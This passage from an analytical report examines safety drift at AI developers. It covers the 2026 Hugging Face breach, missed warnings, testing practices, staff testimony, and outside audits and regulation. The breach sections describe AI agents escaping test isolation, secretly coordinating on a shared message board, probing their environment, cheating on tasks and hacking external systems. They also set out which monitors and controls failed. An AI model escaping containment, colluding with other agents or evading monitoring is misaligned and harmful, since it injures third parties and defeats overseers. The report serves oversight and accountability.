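Anthropic judged that each had posed minimal risk, which is probably fair. It then extended the interval between tests to six months because rushed tests were worse. It also replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, because nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence, and began tracking gaps in its testing methods.

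These were sensible responses, but NASA's engineers also had sensible reasons for revising what counted as acceptable damage to the shuttle's O-rings. In two of the four cases, Anthropic missed a standard and then relaxed it. Unlike the Air Force, it told the public about both the misses and the changes. But a test three days past the three-month mark would no longer count as late, so the company could report better compliance in later years without changing how it tests.

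## Testing, incidents and staff testimony at AI developers

Anthropic chose to publish an account of how well it had followed its own policy. Outsiders more often learn about daily practice at an AI developer because something has gone wrong or an employee has quit.

### Time for testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. In May 2024, the company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week, according to employees who spoke to The Washington Post. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had only days, whereas one tester had spent six months on GPT-4.

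These reports suggest a steep decline, but their figures cover different things. The seven months include all work between training and release, while the single week covers one team's tests. The shorter figures also come from unnamed people. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on GPT-4o, although the launch had been stressful, and in 2025 it said automation had made its testing more efficient.

Automation works reasonably well for tests that consist of thousands of questions, but less well for dangers that take time to appear. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reported that the longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join other agents. A short test with a small computing budget could easily have missed this behavior.

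The dates for GPT-6 Astra give a rough idea of the pace in 2026. On 7 August OpenAI decided that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model on 3 September, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records. OpenAI ran further tests during those four weeks, but an outsider who disagreed with the rating had almost no time to say so before the release.

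### Late and missing system cards

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

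Google and OpenAI had made a public promise on a known date, so their cases come closer to drift than most. Each left the promise in place but decided that a particular release fell outside it, which a company can do many times without changing the rule. Still, a few cases from one year aren't enough to show a trend, and OpenAI published its safety overview of Astra on the day it released the model.

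OpenAI has also kept revising the Astra system card and records the revisions in a change log (OpenAI, 2026). On 22 September, the company updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. A week later, it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Keeping such a log is good practice, and the Air Force had nothing like it when its ban on storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together disappeared. But if developers cover new kinds of products in appendices, the number of system cards will be a worse measure of how much they test.

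### Models without their usual safeguards

Public versions of the leading models have filters that block dangerous requests and are monitored for misuse. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters at a briefing on 29 September 2026 that models inside the companies often lack such protection, as Gioino reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026). Chan had just published a paper with Sam Manning and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. The paper is about the future risk that AI will rapidly speed up its own development, and Chan's criticism of current practice came at the briefing. Chan said missing safeguards were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but did not name one.

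The companies' own admissions are better evidence. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions. OpenAI acknowledged that it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

Developers have a good reason to switch off the filters when testing a model. They need to know whether it can write an attack before they choose safeguards for release, and they can't learn this if the model refuses. But with the filters off, they depend on other protections to contain the model.

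Monitoring, by contrast, doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do. The obstacle to monitoring is more likely the computing power it requires. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Before the breach, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the main training runs, which it considered riskiest.

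Two rival companies had the same gap in monitoring, which suggests a common practice more than a decline at either one. Neither has said that it used to monitor such tests.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models were supposed to work in isolation from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents that escaped ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the trouble:

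- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a shared software service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- 4 and 5 July: agents overloaded the service until it failed. Staff found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline and closed the weaknesses they had found.
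- 7 July: OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate. They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, connected them with the breach on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

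The people who handled the June alert knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for the next response eight days later did not. Similarly, a maintenance chief at Minot had pointed out that a pylon was not ready, but the warning reached only one colleague.

All three alerts fell on a weekend, one of them the day after Independence Day. OpenAI has not said that the timing affected its response, but agents keep working at weekends, when most people are off. Hugging Face may have had a similar weakness. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

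OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. Its technical report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that they "should have". The stronger wording is more accurate, because staff who find that an intruder may have taken over part of a test environment should find out who did it, and how, before restarting the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

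### Which checks failed

OpenAI's accounts make it possible to separate the protections it left off from those it wrongly relied on.

| Safeguard | During the tests | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous requests | Off, to measure the models' full ability | Stronger isolation for tests that need them off |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Missing, though it covered many training runs and most internal coding | Required for all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
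| Isolation from the internet | Tested beforehand and assumed to hold, but a shared service had unknown flaws | Two separate layers of network controls for high-risk work |
| Passing on warnings | Leaders of the July response lacked what other staff had seen | Rules, still in development, on what staff must report and to whom |
| Stopping a test | Continued unless someone decided to stop it | For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can rule out a problem within 30 minutes |

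The change to the stopping rule may be the most important. On-call staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to interrupt one that colleagues wanted finished. This should help most when staff are unsure what they are looking at, as they probably were in June. The rule will work only if they don't routinely dismiss alerts as false alarms, which becomes more tempting as alerts become more frequent.

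OpenAI said its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is probably too optimistic a guide to the next incident, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from this one, and the next may involve unfamiliar behavior. In late September OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped again and that it had paused training for a second time.

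Outside investigators could check only part of this account. Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI asked two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior only for the period from 7 to 13 July. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt also wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had set that week as the scope. The investigation therefore did not cover the sightings in May or the decision of 27 June.

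OpenAI's account is therefore the main source on how its staff handled the warnings. The company was approaching a share sale and had a strong incentive to look competent, which makes its admission that staff let the test run on more credible. The Air Force's 2008 admission that it had lost focus is more credible for a similar reason. OpenAI's explanations call for more caution. It called the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own review found that cheating and probing had been rising during the model's training.

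### Drift or slow adaptation

The lack of monitoring doesn't qualify as safety drift, because there is no sign that OpenAI had ever monitored its hacking tests. Its models became much better at hacking, and its precautions for these tests did not keep up. Bomber crews lost protections that their predecessors had, whereas OpenAI's researchers seem to have had too few protections from the start, or at least too few for the models they had by 2026.

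The handling of the warnings looks more like drift. AI models often cheat on tasks, and OpenAI said it had patched the vast majority of the cheats it had observed. Patching is a reasonable way to deal with a common nuisance, but it may also have led people to see each new case as one more thing to patch, as NASA's engineers did with damaged O-rings. Staff also expect a hacking test to produce something that looks like an attack, so they might have taken the June alert only as a sign that the test was working.

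But one summer can't establish a decline. That would require comparing what staff did in June 2026 with what they did about similar alerts in 2024 or 2025. OpenAI presumably has records of the earlier alerts, and they would be more useful than another account of the breach.

### What the number of incidents shows

In September, Fortune (2026) reported on another incident besides the one involving Hugging Face. OpenAI had confirmed an attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the attack for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI later denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but the denial covered only lawyers. It didn't say when it had learned of the attack.

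The list of incidents can grow even if developers are as careful as before. If one agent run in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a company can expect one incident a year from 100,000 runs and 20 from two million. The same mistake can also lead to a bigger incident when models are more capable, because a weak model that tries to leave its test environment usually fails. OpenAI's report includes failed attempts from May that would probably never have become public if later ones hadn't succeeded.

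Better reporting could also explain some of the increase, but probably less of it. The public first learned about the Hugging Face breach from the victim, and about the wiki from journalists. OpenAI did announce its part in the Hugging Face breach within about a day of making the connection, but both cases suggest that a count based only on companies' voluntary disclosures would have missed some incidents.

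How staff respond to warnings is better evidence of drift than the number of incidents. Stronger models can cause more incidents even when safety practices haven't slipped, but they don't explain why a known warning failed to reach the people in charge.

### The August pause

OpenAI's behavior in August is the best evidence that safety doesn't always lose to speed. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 18 August, OpenAI confirmed that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

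The pause came in August, when OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI formally gave the model that rating on 1 September. It named the Hugging Face breach as one of two developments behind the slowdown, but also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune (2026) reported. The pause would be good evidence that the written rules still worked if the framework alone had caused it, but if the breach was necessary, it looks more like the Air Force's response after 2007, when the service was under close outside scrutiny.

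OpenAI may also have needed to pause sooner. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 25 July that experts thought the models behind the breach might already have reached the level that required a halt. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. Yet it had also written that the agents at Hugging Face found new flaws and successfully attacked "hardened production environments", which seems close to its definition of Critical. It could reply that hundreds of agents had pooled their efforts, used login details that were already exposed online and had far more computing power than its customers get. The practical difference may be small, because OpenAI did stop all training and use of the research model on 25 July, but a rule that depends on a rating works only if the company assigns the rating promptly.

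An earlier delay is useful evidence because no public disaster had forced it. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download and run, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. It was the second delay in four weeks, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. The company released the model in August. A Chinese competitor had just released a strong model when Altman announced the delay, which may have given OpenAI another reason to keep working. But the stated reason is also convincing, because a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

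Neither case shows that OpenAI will wait when waiting means losing a lead. The company said the two-week pause was expensive, but Astra still came out less than a month after the first warning about it. A longer series of cases would be better evidence, especially if it included delays in quiet months.

### What people said when they left

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said the company had put products ahead of safety over the past years. This is the clearest testimony that standards were declining, because it describes a change over time. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time before reaching "a breaking point". He led a research team that competed with product teams for resources, so he was well placed to see the change he described, but he also had a personal stake in the dispute.

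Later that year Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of advanced AI remained at the company. He told Fortune (2024) that people were "sort of individually giving up". His figure suggests a loss of experience as well as of staff, but it is one former employee's estimate and depends on whose work he counted.

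The departures of February 2026 reveal less about safety procedures. News outlets grouped them together, as Barrett did in *AI safety shake-up* (2026), but the people who left had different complaints. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026) called the letter deliberately ambiguous about specifics. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to users being manipulated.

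In the same month, KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* mentioned a safety executive whom OpenAI had fired after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Her departure was a disputed dismissal, so it does not count as a resignation over safety.

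### Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants

David Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, published on 3 October 2026, deals much more directly with how OpenAI works. He had spent three and a half years there and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). These roles made him unusually well placed to compare OpenAI's written rules with its practice.

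Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", looking for problems after release and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems become more capable. He thought the constant rush between launches left too little room for care. According to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), he argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, whose operators can't wait for a meltdown to learn what they should have fixed.

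Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that his colleagues "try to make good choices". This fits most accounts of drift, in which sensible people work under steady pressure. But his main argument doesn't depend on drift. If OpenAI always worked by trial and error, its habits could have stayed the same while the consequences of an error grew more serious. OpenAI would then need a new standard, because it would have no better earlier practice to restore.

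OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. It surely does, and its changes after July were substantial, but more changes of that kind don't answer Robinson's complaint that the company improves its measures in response to failures. OpenAI could have answered him better by citing cases where it had dealt with dangers before anything went wrong, such as the tests that delayed its downloadable model.

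Some people online dismissed Robinson's essay because employees of AI companies can become rich enough to quit on principle. They wanted everyone who resigns this way to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Disclosure would be useful, but the holdings could count for or against a person's credibility. A former employee who still holds shares may lose money by criticizing the company, while one who has sold them all can speak without that risk.

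The more serious problem is that people choose to leave, so former employees can describe what they saw but can't show what most of their colleagues thought. 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司* (2026) describes New York magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work and some thought they could study unemployment better elsewhere. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had worked on making models more capable, and left Anthropic after four months because the models it was about to train frightened him. A company may also make leavers promise not to criticize it if they want to keep their shares, which would silence some of the best-informed witnesses.

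### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly before Robinson's essay appeared. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they broke its rules on access to sensitive information. Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch, which covered Robinson's resignation, had reported no connection between the two events.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and denied being the source of a leak to the press. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Their involvement makes the dismissals look worse, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI was punishing them for this work.

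Both sides could be partly right. A written rule may forbid sharing information that colleagues share with outside experts every day, and the company may then enforce the rule without warning. Rasmussen described this gap between rules and practice. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, said the kind of information mattered a great deal, and OpenAI had not made that clear. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't judge whether the company was fair.

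The dismissals affect how much weight to give other testimony. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, a drop in complaints from inside OpenAI after October would be weak evidence that conditions had improved.

### People who stayed

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 current employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI.

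The letter is a useful check on the testimony of people who left, because its signers still had jobs to lose and far outnumbered them. It shows that worry about the pace of development was common among people who chose to stay. But it is weak evidence about safety drift, since the signers asked governments to act and did not accuse any company of weakening its procedures. Someone could sign it while thinking their own employer was careful and its competitors were not.

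An anonymous survey could reach staff who neither resign nor sign letters. Questions could cover whether they had seen anyone skip a required test in the past year, or whether they would stop a run on a Saturday without calling a manager first. Repeating the same questions every year would show change better than resignation letters can. Low response rates helped spoil the Pentagon's surveys of its nuclear reforms, so employees would have to trust that their answers were anonymous.

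## Outside checks on AI developers

People outside a frontier AI developer can grade it on what it publishes, test its models, or require it to file reports. Six companies are also due to have outside auditors from the end of 2026. Most of these outsiders see only what the developer agrees to show them, and few could stop a release.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest public comparison of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, publishes a new edition about every six months.

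For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from published documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

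*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C- for existential safety, which covers keeping control of far more capable AI.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leaders' scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 out of 4. In the December 2025 edition they were 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08. OpenAI's grade therefore fell from C+ to C on a difference of 0.03 points. If the six domains count equally, one expert changing one domain by a full grade moves a company's score by about 0.02, so such small changes mean little. The changes lower down are larger. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

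The steady scores at the top also don't reflect the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Because the Index averages so many indicators, a company's score can stay flat when it gives up an important promise but publishes more about everything else. Anyone using the Index to look for safety drift therefore needs the reviewers' comments as well as the grades.

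The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and some of its panel are prominent critics of the industry, so the grading is probably severe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the companies' frameworks, which allow weaker safeguards under certain conditions.

A larger limitation is that the panel can't see daily practice. Only five of the eight companies covered in the December edition answered the survey (Fortune, 2025), so the panel had to grade the other three on what they had chosen to publish.

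### Evaluators who test models

METR, a nonprofit research group, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Developers give it free access to their models but don't pay it for these evaluations. The developer decides what METR sees and when. When METR studied GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it more information than usual, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

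The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded government body that depends on developers' consent for early access to models. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. It can warn a developer or its own government about a dangerous model but can't forbid the release.

The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day window for national security agencies to examine the models most capable of hacking. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

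The government has held back releases even without formal power to block them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. These are the clearest cases of outside review delaying a valuable product.

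But testing a model reveals little about the organization that built it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, and the Hugging Face breach began two days later. An outside evaluator could have measured the model's hacking skill perfectly without learning about the holes in OpenAI's test environment or the alert in June.

The White House has not published its framework for evaluating frontier models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so outsiders cannot judge whether the government's tests are demanding. Secrecy may be justified for tests of hacking or biological weapons capabilities, since publishing a test can help attackers or let developers train models to pass it.

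In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer contact could get a serious finding to someone senior more quickly. It could also put pressure on the evaluators when the White House wants a particular model released or company punished.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

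1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

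This design addresses several weaknesses that reviewers found in the Air Force. It covers the organization as well as the model, includes training as well as release, and sends findings to the top of the company. It also applies to a problem that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed, in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, was more hopeful in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, which argues that self-regulation can work if the government and others take part.

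The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed on some with a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Musk's company appears in the agreement as SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A team of its own staff to watch over model safety, an outside auditor under contract, and a public plan and schedule for technical controls |
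| 31 January 2027 | Basic company standards for those controls and, if it can manage it, a meeting of a board committee on compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and companies are due to hire them a month before the minimum standards must exist. An early start could be useful if the auditors help identify missing standards, but less useful if each company writes standards it already meets and pays the auditors to confirm that.

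The board commitment is worded more weakly than the rest. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor, but only "will aim to" have the committee meet. The committee matters because it is the only body in the accord responsible for making executives fix a problem they would rather leave alone.

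At its first meeting, in October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks and asked Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, to set up a way of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It told developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A good reporting system would help outsiders learn about events like the Hugging Face breach sooner, but only if the company recognizes the incident first.

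### European and state law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that qualify it for this label if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter must write a safety framework, send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already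 shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable.

The Commission has more power than any examiner described so far. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it could enforce these duties. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

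The Act's main weakness for detecting drift is that these duties center on models a company puts on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Kierans and colleagues warn that a company can use models internally to speed up its research without regulators knowing about them.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly fills this gap. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a model, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is little for companies of this size.

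New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess the developers. That regulator supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining organizations, though not AI companies.

Neither state makes a developer hire an outside auditor. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the law should require an outside auditor to publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. Congress could override state laws, but Anthropic wants that only if the federal rules are at least as strict, according to The Decoder.

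### What each examiner can see and do

The table compares these arrangements with evaluators who work inside a company, which Anthropic has begun to try.

| Examiner | Examines | Who chooses and pays | Notice | Staff interviews | Who receives the findings | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Mostly the organization | The institute, with donors' money | Regular editions and a survey | No | The public | No |
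| METR | Mostly the model | The developer invites it; METR charges no fee | Agreed beforehand | Depends on the project | The developer, usually then the public | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mostly the model | The government pays; the developer grants early access | Agreed beforehand | No general right | The developer and government; some results are public | No |
| US government center | Mostly the model | The government pays; access is voluntary | Agreed beforehand | No general right | The government and developer | Not by law, though developers have agreed to delays |
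| Auditors under the accord | The organization's controls | The company | Left to the company and auditor | Left to the company and auditor | A committee of the company's board | Only if the company decides to stop |
| EU code and AI Act | Both | The company picks evaluators; the Commission can appoint its own | Reports at release, and requests from the Commission | Mainly written questions | The AI Office | Yes, in Europe |
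| California and New York laws | Mostly the organization's reports | No outside auditor required | Deadlines for reports | No general right | State officials, partly the public | No, but the states can seek fines |
| Embedded evaluators | Both | The company, while this is voluntary | None needed | Yes, in principle | Depends on the agreement | Not by themselves |

### Research on audits and safety cases

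Published research on auditing AI companies still relies heavily on other industries. Kierans and colleagues compared AI development with nuclear power, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity. They cite work on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where companies followed formal compliance procedures but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". They want AI developers to document how they handle new risks and why they accept particular trade-offs. Such documents would give auditors valuable evidence about drift by showing who relaxed a safeguard and whether anyone assessed the consequences.

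The paper also argues that voluntary standards have some legal force. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, and following common practice isn't always enough. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lacking a working radio receiver, even though most tugs didn't have one. A company that promised to hire an auditor and didn't could therefore have trouble defending itself in a lawsuit after an accident. But such a lawsuit can succeed only after someone has suffered harm and can trace it to the company.

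Some researchers want developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear industry has long used them. A safety case suits new technology because it doesn't depend on a fixed checklist, and a reviewer can challenge any step.

Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer that has released a dozen models without disaster could easily make the same mistake. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who looks for flaws rather than one who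 checks that each section is complete.

The AI Now Institute makes a broader criticism, calling capability tests and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, "a weak substitute" for the established methods of testing whether a system is fit for its purpose. Its argument concerns military AI, where the purpose can be fairly specific. The established methods won't transfer directly to a general-purpose model, because it has no single purpose to test against. But the criticism applies well to a company's test environment, which was specifically meant to keep agents away from the internet.

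### Whistleblowers

Employees can see problems that scheduled audits will miss, such as a team skipping a test that the framework requires. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief their directors every quarter.

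These protections are narrow. An engineer on a product team who notices a skipped test may fall outside them, although California's general law protects workers who report lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't cover someone who takes the information to a journalist or to METR. It makes sense to limit what employees can give outsiders, because the material may help someone steal a model or build a weapon. But a researcher who isn't sure which disclosures are allowed will probably make none, especially after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

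The EU code commits its signers not to retaliate against staff who report concerns to the AI Office. But even a good written policy can fail. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. To check whether a reporting channel works, an auditor could ask how many reports it received, what the company did about them and whether the people who made them still work there.

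### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

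Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access to the company without waiting for its rivals. The access is permanent, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists outside evaluators among five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing development generally.

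Amodei's reason is persuasive. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who is there every day depends less on what the company chooses to disclose. The company also can't prepare for a visit by choosing its most careful staff, as Air Force commanders did. An embedded evaluator who had seen both OpenAI's alert in June and the restart in July might have connected them.

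Bank supervisors have legal authority, but even they do not always get problems fixed quickly enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, who had found many of its problems. A private evaluator at an AI company lacks legal authority.

People who share an office for years may also come to think alike. For this reason, the Defense Science Board wanted inspectors to avoid helping the units they graded. Amodei's evaluators would both check the company's compliance and help with its alignment work. Someone who helped design a training method will find it harder to call it unsafe. Companies could reduce the problem by rotating evaluators or giving the two jobs to different people, but few people are qualified.

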